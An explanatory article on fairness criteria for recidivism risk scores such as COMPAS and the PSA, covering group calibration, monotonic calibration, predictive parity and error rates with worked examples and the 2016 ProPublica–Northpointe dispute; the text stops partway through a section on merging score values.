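# Group calibration and monotonic calibration as fairness criteria for recidivism risk scores

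## Recidivism risk scores and the rates used to judge them

A recidivism risk score is a number meant to indicate how likely a person accused or convicted of a crime is to reoffend. Courts, prisons and probation services in several countries use such scores, and researchers have proposed many tests of whether a score is fair to racial and other groups. One test, group calibration, requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. Another, monotonic calibration, requires that people with higher scores reoffend at higher rates. Both tests use a few terms for rates, many of which became familiar outside statistics through a 2016 dispute over one widely used score.

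### Who uses the scores

Statistical prediction of reoffending dates back to the early 1900s, according to *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020), which compared new prediction models with two existing scores. American jurisdictions now use risk scores in decisions about bail, parole, probation and sometimes sentencing. Sentencing is the least common of these uses, according to the paper, because American criminal justice holds that punishment should be based on past crimes. Canada uses Static-2002 for violent and sexual reoffending, the Netherlands uses Quickscan, and the United Kingdom uses the Offender Group Reconviction Scale for people on probation.

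The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, is a common American tool at the bail stage. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) provides guidance and training for the tool. Its *About the Public Safety Assessment* reports that Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide, that many counties use it locally, and that it is used for hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. The judge still makes the bail decision. Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues (2025) observe in *Jurisdictional resource factors influencing adoption and implementation of the public safety assessment* that adoption of such tools is still growing.

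The First Step Act of 2018 required the government to build a risk and needs assessment for people in federal custody, and the result, PATTERN, estimates their risk of crime after release (National Institute of Justice, *Predicting Recidivism*). The Act also requires the Department of Justice to review and revalidate the system every year.

The best-known score is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its maker, equivant (formerly Northpointe), sells it in a suite with modules for pretrial, jail, probation, prison and parole work.

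### What the numbers look like

A COMPAS risk score is a rank from 1 to 10. The software computes a raw value from a person's record and answers, then ranks it against the values of a reference population, the norm group, which is divided into ten roughly equal parts. In an example from Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a person who scores 4 looks less risky than about 60% of the norm group and riskier than about 30%. The guide labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. It also warns that a score has meaning only relative to the norm group, so a low score for violence need not indicate a low risk of violence if that group consists of highly violent offenders.

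The PSA uses nine facts about a person's age, record and current charge. Seven of them determine the New Criminal Activity score, which concerns a new arrest before trial. Points for these seven add up to a raw total between 0 and 13, which a published table converts to a scale of 1 to 6 (APPR, *How the PSA Works*). APPR (2022) requires courts to show judges the converted score, but the judges in the Kentucky data that Wang and colleagues studied saw the raw total and a label of low, medium or high risk.

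Machine-learning models usually produce a third kind of number, a value between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but may not be accurate as one. A COMPAS decile score is not a probability. In a New York probation study by DCJS, the state's criminal justice agency, 64.1% of people with a score of 10 were rearrested within the study period.

### Score, outcome and group

For all of these tools, S is the risk score, on whatever scale the tool uses, with higher numbers meant to indicate higher risk. Y is the outcome, which is 1 if the person has a recorded reoffense within a fixed period and 0 otherwise. G is the person's group, defined by a sensitive attribute such as race or sex.

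The measured recidivism rate depends on how Y is defined. Wang and colleagues counted a new charge in Kentucky only if it led to a conviction, and found that 20.4% of people reoffended within two years. In Broward County, Florida, where they lacked conviction data for later charges, they counted any new charge and got 45.5%. Some of that gap must come from differences between the places and some from the definitions. Under either definition, a person whose crime goes undetected has Y = 0, and a person arrested without good cause may have Y = 1. Wang and colleagues preferred convictions because a model trained on unproven charges may end up predicting whom the police tend to arrest.

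Nearly every fairness test in this field compares conditional probabilities. P(Y = 1 | S = s) is the share who reoffend among people with score s, where the vertical bar means "among". P(Y = 1 | G = g) is the share who reoffend among members of group g, known as the group's base rate. P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) is the share who reoffend among members of group g with score s.

A threshold, t, converts a score into a yes/no classification. People with S at or above t count as high risk, and everyone else counts as low risk. Combining these two classes with the two outcomes gives four cells. The table shows the number of Black and white defendants in Broward County in each cell, using counts from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a methods paper by ProPublica, the investigative news organisation whose reporting began the dispute. The threshold is 5, so "high risk" includes the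 labels medium and high.

| | Low risk (S from 1 to 4) | High risk (S from 5 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| **Did not reoffend (Y = 0)** | True negatives: 990 Black, 1,139 white | False positives: 805 Black, 349 white |
| **Reoffended (Y = 1)** | False negatives: 532 Black, 461 white | True positives: 1,369 Black, 505 white |

Three rates come out of these cells:

- The false positive rate, P(S ≥ t | Y = 0), is the share of non-reoffenders classed as high risk. For Black defendants it is 805 out of 1,795, or 44.8%. For white defendants it is 349 out of 1,488, or 23.5%.
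- The false negative rate, P(S < t | Y = 1), is the share of reoffenders classed as low risk: 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants.
- The positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | S ≥ t), is the share of people classed as high risk who do reoffend: 63.0% for Black defendants and 59.1% for white defendants.

A score has equalized odds if both error rates are the same in every group. It has predictive parity if the positive predictive value is the same in every group. Some definitions of predictive parity also require the negative predictive value, the share of people classed as low risk who do not reoffend, to be the same in every group.

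Each error rate is a cell of the table divided by its row total, and the predictive value is a cell divided by its column total, which makes them easy to confuse. For example, the 1,369 Black defendants in the bottom right cell are 72% of the Black defendants who reoffended and 63% of the Black defendants classed as high risk.

### The dispute of 2016

In May 2016 ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, where courts used the scores in deciding whom to release before trial. *Machine Bias* opened with two arrests for petty theft. An 18-year-old Black woman with a record of juvenile misdemeanours had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, and COMPAS gave her an 8. A 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery had shoplifted tools, and COMPAS gave him a 3. Two years later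 she had no new charges, and he was serving an eight-year sentence for a later theft. In the table's terms, she was a false positive and he was a false negative.

The reporters concluded that the software was biased against Black people. Two cases cannot show a pattern, so this conclusion rested mainly on the counts. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be classified as high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to be classified as low-risk.

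Northpointe rejected ProPublica's analysis and pointed out that, among people classed as high risk, about the same share of each group went on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) identifies this test as predictive parity. A judge could therefore give the high-risk label the same weight for a Black defendant as for a white one. ProPublica answered that this was the standpoint of the tool's customers, mainly judges, and that things look very different to defendants, especially those it wrongly marks as future criminals.

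It is now common to say that both sides were right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says so because the two sides measured different things, which cannot both be equal across groups when base rates differ. This is a fair account of the arithmetic, although Northpointe's predictive values were only approximately equal. They differ by about four percentage points, while each error rate differs by about twenty. Among defendants classed as low risk, the same counts give a reoffending rate of 35% for Black defendants and 29% for white defendants, so the stricter version of predictive parity holds slightly less well.

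Critics also attacked ProPublica's threshold of 5, and some thought it should be 8, where the label "high" begins. ProPublica chose 5 because Northpointe's own guide said that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. Chouldechova computed the error rates at every possible cut-off and found an imbalance across the whole range.

ProPublica meant to compare people over a full two years, but *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the data set included too many reoffenders. With a proper cut-off on the date of scoring, the overall reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%, so the base rates and predictive values in the table are unreliable as absolute figures. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, and ProPublica's main finding still holds. Each error rate is calculated within one row of the table. The extra reoffenders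 add to the bottom row without changing the proportions in the top one, and if their scores are much like those of other reoffenders, the proportions in the bottom row also hold. Predictive values change because they combine both rows.

Wang and colleagues point to follow-up research in which a model that used only age produced a gap in both error rates similar to the one found for COMPAS. Unequal error rates do not show that a tool takes race into account, because they can arise from any predictor that is distributed differently among the groups.

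### Why most criteria do not fit a many-valued score

Both sides in 2016 argued about a classification, but COMPAS gives ten possible scores. Classifying both a 5 and a 10 as high risk discards the difference between them. A ten-point scale has nine possible thresholds, each with its own pair of error rates and its own predictive value. The false positive rate of COMPAS therefore depends on which threshold is chosen, and a score could in principle pass a test at one threshold and fail it at the next.

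Much of the fairness literature starts after that choice. Tolan (2018), in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, a review for the European Commission's research centre, sorts group fairness criteria by the information they use. Demographic parity uses only the classifications and requires that the same share of each group be classed as high risk. In the Broward counts, the shares are 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. Error-rate criteria compare the classifications with the outcomes. Tolan lists calibration as the family of criteria for risk scores themselves.

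Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they wanted to check their own models and the PSA for fairness. They had decided not to convert scores into yes/no predictions, partly because the tools in use are not binary and partly because they wanted scores that express a range of risk. This ruled out demographic parity and related criteria. Three other criteria could still apply to a many-valued score, but Wang and colleagues set them aside for other reasons.

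Fairness through unawareness means that a model does not use the sensitive attribute. Wang and colleagues did not adopt this criterion because other features can stand in for the missing one, as age can for race when the groups differ in age. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar scores, which depends on a subjective judgment about what makes two people similar. Class balance requires that reoffenders have the same average score in every group, and that non-reoffenders do too. If a model gives higher scores to people with more prior offences, and Black defendants have more of them on average, the model will tend to fail class balance, even if prior offences predict reoffending equally well in both groups. Whether that failure is a fault depends on whether one regards the count of prior offences as racially biased, a question Wang and colleagues left outside their study.

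This last exclusion differs in kind from the first. Class balance can be applied to a scale of 0 to 13, but it was excluded to avoid ruling on prior offences. Calibration does not entirely avoid such rulings, because it takes the recorded outcome at face value, and records of arrests and charges raise much the same doubt as records of prior offences. Error rates can also remain relevant when a score has many values. Kentucky's judges saw a label beside the number, as do users of COMPAS, and because a label classifies people using thresholds, anyone can compute its error rates.

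The two remaining criteria were calibration, in its group and monotonic forms, and what Wang and colleagues called balanced group AUC. The AUC of a score is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every reoffender scores higher than every non-reoffender. Balanced group AUC is met when the AUC is about the same in each group. In Kentucky, the PSA's raw New Criminal Activity score had an AUC of 0.692 among African-American defendants and 0.713 among white defendants, a difference Wang and colleagues regarded as small.

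Equal AUC means that a score sorts people about as well within one group as within another, but it doesn't measure how scores compare between groups. If a clerk added three points to the scores of only the Black defendants in Kentucky, the order within each group and both AUCs would stay the same, yet a score of 7 would now correspond to a different reoffending rate depending on the defendant's race. Detecting such a change requires comparing the groups' reoffending rates at each score. Group calibration requires those rates to match.

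## Group calibration: equal scores, equal reoffending rates

A risk score has group calibration if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whichever group they belong to. In symbols:

A risk score satisfies group calibration if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. Formally, P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) for every score s and every pair of groups a and b, where Y = 1 means that a person reoffends, S is the person's score, and G is their group.

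Suppose that 45% of the Black defendants with a score of 6 reoffend. Group calibration then requires that 45% of the white defendants with a score of 6 reoffend, and that the two rates also match at every other score. Someone who knows a defendant's score would then learn nothing more about the chance of reoffending from the defendant's race.

### An example with four scores

An imaginary population illustrates the condition. Groups A and B have 1,000 members each, and everyone gets a score from 1 to 4.

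| Score | Reoffending rate, both groups | Group A: people (reoffenders) | Group B: people (reoffenders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 400 (80) | 100 (20) |
| 2 | 0.4 | 300 (120) | 200 (80) |
| 3 | 0.6 | 200 (120) | 300 (180) |
| 4 | 0.8 | 100 (80) | 400 (320) |
| All | | 1,000 (400) | 1,000 (600) |

The two groups reoffend at the same rate at each score, so the score has group calibration. Their base rates still differ, at 0.4 in group A and 0.6 in group B. Group calibration allows this difference as long as the score accounts for all of it, which it does here because most of group B has high scores and most of group A has low ones.

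The definition doesn't tie a score of 3 to any particular chance of reoffending. The four rates could be 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, and the score would still pass. Converting scores to probabilities is a separate step. The definition also doesn't restrict how many people from each group receive each score.

Group calibration does not even require higher scores to go with higher reoffending rates. If everyone with a 1 swapped scores with everyone with a 4, the lowest score would go with the highest reoffending rate in both groups, and the score would still have group calibration. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) gives the extreme case, in which every reoffender scores 0 and every non-reoffender scores 1. This score meets the condition, although a judge who took it at face value would release every reoffender and no one else.

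They also consider meeting the condition for every possible division of a population into groups, which requires only that no reoffender share a score with a non-reoffender. If two did share a score, one could put each in a group of one, and the reoffending rates at that score would be 1 and 0. The backwards score also meets the condition for every division. Nielsen and Stewart count this against the condition as an ideal of fairness, since a stricter condition, in which the rate must also equal the score, would require perfect prediction.

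### Origins in educational testing

Researchers were applying a closely related criterion to college entrance exams half a century before the argument over COMPAS. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces it to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when the public began to ask whether tests for jobs and education discriminated by race. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. Her definition uses a single regression line to predict a later result, such as college grades, from the test score. The test is biased with respect to a subgroup if the line consistently predicts results that are too high or too low for its members.

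Cleary (1968) tried this on the SAT, the American college entrance test, at three state-supported colleges. She identified Black students from admissions office data, a list from the civil rights organisation NAACP, and class photographs. She found little evidence that the SAT was a biased predictor of grades. Later and larger studies found that it overpredicted Black students' grades. That kind of error may help an applicant, but a defendant is likely to be worse off if a score overpredicts reoffending.

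Cleary's criterion differs slightly from group calibration, which compares the groups separately at each score without assuming a straight-line relationship between scores and results. Cleary's criterion concerns average errors around a straight line, so two groups can share a line even if their results differ at particular scores, provided the differences cancel out. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, the two criteria match only when scores and results follow a joint normal distribution.

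In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that discussions of fairness had assumed that the outcome a test predicts was "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure". If college grades are biased, a test that predicts them equally well for everyone inherits the bias. A risk score checked against arrests likewise inherits any bias in the arrests.

### One property, many names

Chouldechova took the criterion from this testing literature and renamed it. In the October 2016 version of her paper, she calls a score "test-fair" if, at each value, reoffending rates are equal across groups, and gives "well-calibrated" in brackets. The February 2017 version uses only "well-calibrated". This name is confusing because, as Wang and colleagues point out, statisticians normally use it for a stronger property, which requires that among people with a score of s, the share who reoffend is exactly s. Wang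 and colleagues call the weaker property group calibration.

Other authors use different names for group calibration. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) calls it simply "calibration" and gives "matching conditional frequencies" as a synonym. Nielsen and Stewart call it Predictive Equity, and *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) calls it "calibration between groups". The usual term in machine learning is sufficiency, which Benger and Ligett define in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) as the outcome being independent of the group once the score is known.

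"Calibration within groups" usually means something stronger than group calibration. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) defines it as equal rates across groups that also equal the score, r. A footnote there mentions a weaker notion without the final "= r", which is group calibration. "Weak calibration" is a natural label for it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, also use "calibration within groups" in the strong sense. They infer from it that nobody with a score of 0 can belong to the positive class (here, reoffenders). Group calibration would allow a third of the people with a score of 0 to reoffend, as long as it was a third in every group.

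Benger and Ligett also use "group-calibrated" for the strong property. The difference hardly matters for their results, because relabelling the values of a score that has sufficiency can make it group-calibrated in the strong sense. In the four-score example, this means replacing 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

The most confusing overlap is with predictive parity. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023) uses the term for the condition on scores and treats it as a synonym for sufficiency. Chouldechova, like most contributors to the COMPAS debate, uses it for a condition on the high-risk label. Readers can tell which property a paper means by any of these terms by checking the formula. A condition on S = s that ends in "= s" is the strong property, the same condition without that ending is group calibration, and a condition on S ≥ t concerns a classification.

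### Applying the definition to real data

No real score satisfies the definition exactly. If 50 Black and 47 white defendants have a score of 6, their reoffending rates will almost never be identical, even if the underlying risks are. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the equals sign with "approximately equal". They do not say how close the rates must be, so whether a score counts as calibrated depends partly on the judgment of the person reading the chart.

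Small samples can also show a gap between groups where none exists. Suppose the true reoffending rate at a given score is 60% in both groups, and a study includes 50 people from each group with that score. The observed rates will differ by ten percentage points or more over a third of the time, by chance alone. Wang and colleagues had this problem with the Broward County data. Dividing it by race or sex and then by score left subgroups so small that the results were noisy, so they reported fairness results only for Kentucky.

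Group calibration is harder to check when scores can take many values, because almost no two people will have exactly the same score. A machine-learning model might give one person 0.61283 and the next 0.61291. The usual solution, as *Machine learning fairness notions* explains, is to divide the scale into intervals, or bins, and treat all scores in a bin as equal.

The rate P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) is undefined if nobody in group g has the score s, so Nielsen and Stewart compare groups only at scores that both receive. If scores are not binned and everyone has a different score, there is nothing to compare, and group calibration holds automatically. It would hold even if every Black defendant had a very high score and every white defendant a very low one. A check for group calibration is therefore informative only where the groups' scores overlap, and a study should report how many people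 from each group have each score.

Binning scores can also distort the comparison between groups. Suppose an analyst merges the four scores in the example into two bins, 1 to 2 and 3 to 4. In the upper bin, 200 of the 300 people from group A reoffend, a rate of 0.667, compared with 500 of the 700 from group B, a rate of 0.714. The original score has no gap, but the binned score has a gap of nearly five percentage points, because most of group A's members in the upper bin have a 3 and most of group B's have a 4.

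*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that calibration must be assessed carefully when scores have been grouped into categories. This applies to COMPAS, whose decile scores are bins of a raw value. A small gap in reoffending rates between Black and white defendants with a decile score of 7 might mean that the raw value lacks group calibration, or only that the two groups have different raw values within the decile. Narrower bins make the second explanation less likely, but each contains fewer people, so the rates are noisier.

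Groups can also have equal outcome rates at some scores but not at others. In a hiring example in *Machine learning fairness notions*, men and women have equal rates at scores of 0.4 and 0.85 but not at 0.7 and 0.8, so the score as a whole lacks group calibration. In recidivism scoring, a gap at scores where every judge would release the defendant does less harm than one near the point where decisions change.

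### Why group calibration does not guarantee predictive parity

The binning example also shows the effect of a threshold. Classing everyone with a score of 3 or more as high risk gives a positive predictive value of 0.667 in group A and 0.714 in group B, so predictive parity fails even though group calibration holds perfectly. The next table shows the same calculation at each possible threshold.

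| Threshold | High risk who reoffend: A | High risk who reoffend: B | Low risk who reoffend: A | Low risk who reoffend: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.600 | nobody | nobody |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.644 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.356 | 0.467 |

A group's positive predictive value is a weighted average of the reoffending rates at the scores at or above the threshold, with weights that depend on how many of the group's members have each score. Group calibration makes the rates equal across groups, but not the weights. At a threshold of 1, everyone is classed as high risk, so the predictive value is the group's base rate. At a threshold of 4, only one score counts as high risk, so the two groups have the same predictive value. But the low-risk class then combines three scores, and the groups' reoffending rates in that class differ by 11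 percentage points. No threshold in the example achieves the stricter form of predictive parity, which requires the groups to match in both classes.

A score that is well-calibrated in Chouldechova's sense can fail predictive parity at a given threshold because the groups' score distributions differ. The two conditions coincide if the score has only two values. In October 2016, Chouldechova wrote that equal predictive values follow from test fairness and that this is "easily verified", but she corrected this in the February 2017 revision.

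Her charts of COMPAS fit this account. She found that the decile scores were approximately group-calibrated and met predictive parity at thresholds of 5 and above. They cannot meet it at a threshold of 1 because the predictive values there are the base rates, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in her data.

Predictive parity doesn't imply group calibration either. Suppose two groups each have 100 people with a score of 3 and 100 with a score of 4. The reoffending rates at those scores are 0.6 and 0.8 in the first group, and 0.5 and 0.9 in the second. Both groups have a predictive value of 0.7 at a threshold of 3, but their reoffending rates differ at each score. Northpointe's 2016 defence of COMPAS rested on predictive values, so it was not by itself evidence of group calibration.

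Group calibration is also a property of the score and doesn't depend on any threshold, whereas predictive parity depends on the threshold a court or agency chooses. A score's developer therefore can't guarantee predictive parity in advance. Hutchinson and Mitchell find a similar distinction in older literature on testing. Cleary treated bias as a property of the test, while Robert Linn, who introduced equal predictive values as a criterion in 1973 without advocating it, treated fairness as a property of how people use the test.

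### Restoring parity with a randomized rule

Benger and Ligett note that some other fairness criteria still hold after a threshold is applied. If reoffenders have the same distribution of scores in every group, and non-reoffenders do too, any single threshold gives the groups equal error rates. Sufficiency may not hold, because it conditions on the score, and replacing ten scores with two labels changes the sets of people whose reoffending rates must match. Benger and Ligett show that a group-calibrated score can still produce labels that satisfy the stricter form of predictive parity, but generally only by treating the groups differently and leaving some classifications to chance.

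Let b be a group's base rate, h the share of the group classed as high risk, p the reoffending rate among those classed as high risk and q the rate among those classed as low risk. Then b = hp + (1 − h)q. If p and q must be the same in both groups, each group's base rate determines the share of its members classed as high risk: h = (b − q) / (p − q).

In the four-score example, group A keeps its threshold of 3, which gives p = 2/3 and q = 2/7. For group B to have the same two rates, h must be 0.825, so 825 of its 1,000 members must be classified as high risk. Benger and Ligett prove that, for a fixed h, p is highest when people are taken from the top score downwards and chosen at random within the last score needed. Group B has 700 people with scores of 3 and 4, so the other 125 must come from the 200 people with a score of 2. On average, 550 of the 825 (two thirds) and 50 of the remaining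 175 (two sevenths) will reoffend, so predictive parity now holds in both classes.

In this example the top-down rule happens to give the right p. When it gives a higher p than the other group can match, Benger and Ligett mix in classifications that ignore the score, which moves p and q towards the group's base rate. Their algorithm searches the pairs of p and q that both groups can reach and picks the best one by some measure, such as accuracy.

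They tried this on ProPublica's COMPAS data for Black and white defendants. COMPAS is only approximately group-calibrated, so they calculated the reoffending rate at each decile score for all defendants together and used that rate for both groups. Any gap must therefore come from the groups' different score distributions. The first row below uses a single cut-off, which classes people as high risk if the reoffending rate for their score is at least one half.

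| Rule | High risk who reoffend: white | High risk who reoffend: Black | Low risk who reoffend: white | Low risk who reoffend: Black | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | 66.1% | 68.1% | 32.7% | 36.2% | 66.3% |
| Rule with parity | 64.5% | 64.5% | 33.5% | 33.5% | 65.6% |

The gaps under the single cut-off are only 2 and 3.5 percentage points, and removing them lowers accuracy by less than one point. The gaps can be larger in other settings. With American credit scores, Benger and Ligett found that a single cut-off gave predictive values of 91% for white borrowers and 79% for Black borrowers.

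Giving the label the same meaning in both groups reduces accuracy and also treats people with the same score differently. In the four-score example, a person with a score of 2 has a 62.5% chance of being classed as high risk in group B and no chance in group A, although 40% of people with that score reoffend in both groups. The COMPAS rule has a similar effect. It classes every Black defendant with a score of 5 or more as high risk, but no threshold gives the required rates for white defendants, and the nearest one is 6. This unequal treatment is hard to defend to someone who valued group calibration for letting judges treat equal scores alike.

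In the 1980s, the US Employment Service used one practice of this kind, ranking applicants' test results within their own ethnic group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned it, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell. That ban concerned hiring and does not settle what a criminal court may do.

If the score is only approximately calibrated, the method can leave a gap between groups in either rate of up to twice the largest calibration error, although the gap was usually much smaller in Benger and Ligett's simulations. The method also requires a pair of rates that every group can reach, which becomes less likely to exist as the number of groups grows.

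## Monotonic calibration: higher scores, higher reoffending rates

Monotonic calibration requires that people with higher scores reoffend at higher rates. Group calibration has no such requirement because it never compares one score with another. Researchers have defined monotonic calibration in at least three ways, and a risk score can meet one definition but not another.

### Three definitions

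Wang and colleagues state the condition for the whole population. For any two scores s₁ < s₂,

P(Y = 1 | S = s₁) < P(Y = 1 | S = s₂).

In this formula, the reoffending rate at each score covers everyone with that score, regardless of group. The rate must strictly increase with the score, so the condition fails if two scores have the same rate.

Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, uses "monotonic calibration" for a condition stronger than group calibration. The score must have group calibration, so that a single curve, c(s), gives the reoffending rate at score s in both groups, and that curve must be increasing and not constant almost everywhere. "Not constant almost everywhere" would be redundant if "increasing" ruled out flat stretches, so Camp evidently allows them. Rates of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 would therefore meet Camp's condition but not the one Wang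 and colleagues use. Camp added the requirement that the curve rise to exclude degenerate scores that do not correspond to outcomes in any natural way, and needed it for a theorem on error rates. According to Camp, such scores are rare in practice, and most models with group calibration also meet the stronger condition.

The third definition comes from research on screening job candidates. Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, define within-group monotonicity. For every group g, and any two scores s₁ < s₂ that members of g have,

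P(Y = 1 | S = s₁, G = g) ≤ P(Y = 1 | S = s₂, G = g).

As scores rise within a group, the reoffending rate may stay flat but must never fall. The groups may have quite different rates at the same score. If a clerk added three points to every Black defendant's score, monotonicity would still hold within each group, because the criterion only compares defendants in the same group.

Small samples make these comparisons less reliable, as they do for group calibration. If the true reoffending rates at two neighbouring scores are 60% and 65%, and a study includes 50 people with each score, there is about a one-in-three chance that the observed rate will be no higher at the higher score.

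### Group calibration does not put scores in order

In the four-score example, people with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 had reoffending rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in both groups. Suppose the agency relabels these scores as 3, 1, 4 and 2, respectively.

| New score | Old score | Reoffending rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.6 |

The same people share a score as before, so group calibration still holds. But the reoffending rate now goes up, down and up again as the score increases, which breaks all three definitions of monotonicity. If a court detains everyone with a new score of 3 or 4, then 40% of the people it detains would have reoffended, compared with 60% of the people it releases.

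Adding monotonic calibration to group calibration fixes this. The pooled rate at a score is a weighted average of the groups' rates:

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = Σ P(G = g | S = s) × P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g), summed over the groups g.

Under group calibration, every group's reoffending rate at score s is c(s). The pooled rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so it is also c(s), whatever the mix of groups at that score. If the pooled rate strictly increases with the score, so does each group's rate. Group calibration and monotonic calibration together therefore give within-group monotonicity. They give Camp's condition too, except that Camp would also accept rates that stay flat over some scores.

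Real scores are only approximately calibrated by group, but a version of the argument still holds. If each group's reoffending rate is within three percentage points of the pooled rate at every score, then a rise of more than six points in the pooled rate from one score to a higher one guarantees a rise within each group. If the pooled rate rises by less than that, the rate within a group could fall.

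### A pooled rise can hide a fall in every group

Without group calibration, the pooled reoffending rate and the rates within each group can move in opposite directions as scores rise. In this example, members of group B reoffend much more often than members of group A with the same score.

| Score | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 people, rate 0.30 | 100 people, rate 0.70 | 1,000 people, rate 0.34 |
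| 2 | 100 people, rate 0.20 | 900 people, rate 0.60 | 1,000 people, rate 0.56 |

The pooled reoffending rate rises by 22 percentage points from score 1 to score 2, so the score has monotonic calibration. But within each group, the rate falls by ten points. The pooled rate rises only because the mix of groups changes: most people with a score of 1 belong to group A, and most people with a score of 2 belong to group B.

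This is a case of Simpson's paradox. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) describes the paradox as one population having a higher average than another, even though the order reverses at every value of another variable. Here the two populations are the people with each of the two scores, and the other variable is the group. Okati and colleagues note that such reversals have occurred in several real-world domains where group membership affects both the features a model uses and the outcome.

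The opposite reversal is just as easy to construct. Swap the group sizes and let the rates rise within each group:

| Score | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 people, rate 0.20 | 900 people, rate 0.60 | 1,000 people, rate 0.56 |
| 2 | 900 people, rate 0.30 | 100 people, rate 0.70 | 1,000 people, rate 0.34 |

This score satisfies within-group monotonicity but not monotonic calibration. It would work for an official who compares people only within their own group. But a court that applied one threshold to everyone would detain 1,000 people with a reoffending rate of 34% and release 1,000 with a rate of 56%.

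The next table applies every definition to the examples so far. "Flat steps" means rates of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 in both groups.

| Example | Group calibration | Monotonic calibration | Camp's condition | Within-group monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relabelled four scores | Yes | No | No | No |
| Flat steps | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pooled rise, falls within groups | No | Yes | No | No |
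| Pooled fall, rises within groups | No | No | No | Yes |

### The harm under a threshold

Suppose that, in the example where the reoffending rate rises with the score only when the groups are pooled, a court detains everyone with a score of 2. In group A, it detains 100 people whose reoffending rate is 20% and releases 900 whose rate is 30%. In group B, it detains people whose rate is 60% and releases people whose rate is 70%. A detained member of either group could fairly complain that the court released riskier members of the same group.

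Okati and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a group's rate is higher at some score below the threshold than at some score above it. They describe the harm in hiring, where a qualified candidate loses a place on the shortlist to a less promising candidate from the same group. In detention decisions, a high score brings a penalty, so the person wronged is the less risky one with the higher score.

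The public loses as well. The court could exchange 100 detained members of each group for 100 released members of the same group. It would detain as many people from each group as before, but 580 of the people detained would otherwise reoffend, instead of 560. But the court would have to take group membership into account to make this exchange.

"Riskier" here refers to averages, and some people in group A with a score of 2 are more likely to reoffend than most of those with a score of 1. The complaint also depends on how one divides the population, since a score that is monotonic within each race may not be monotonic within each sex or age band. A useful score could not satisfy the condition for every possible division, so someone has to decide which groups matter. If even one reoffender had a lower score than one non-reoffender, those two people would form a group in which the reoffending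 rate falls from 1 to 0 as the score rises.

Even if the score is sound, a court's decision rule can also select lower-risk people over higher-risk people in the same group. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, call a rule fair within groups if everyone it selects has a higher probability of the outcome than everyone it passes over in the same group. They think this requirement is often morally justified, and give the detention of defendants with a very high risk of violent crime as an example. But they found that a rule that enforces predictive parity can violate it.

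In the original four-score example, a threshold of 2 gives group A a positive predictive value of 0.533. No threshold can bring group B's value below its base rate of 0.6, so a court that wanted the two to match would have to leave out some of group B's highest scorers. Baumann and colleagues show that under predictive parity, a decision-maker's best rule for a group is sometimes an upper limit, which selects the members least likely to reoffend and passes over the most likely. If the reoffending rates must match in the low-risk class too, the best rule selects some lower-risk people over higher-risk ones in all groups but one.

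Other fairness adjustments can have a similar effect. *Reranking individuals* (2024) reports that several methods for equalizing outcomes between groups change the order of individuals within each group, which changes who gets which label. Using a separate threshold for each group preserves that order.

### Repairing a score by merging its values

Okati and colleagues restore within-group monotonicity by merging some of a score's values. Everyone whose old score falls in a merged set gets the same new score, the set's average outcome rate. Each merger discards information, so they aim to keep as many separate values as possible while ensuring that no group's outcome rate falls as the score rises.

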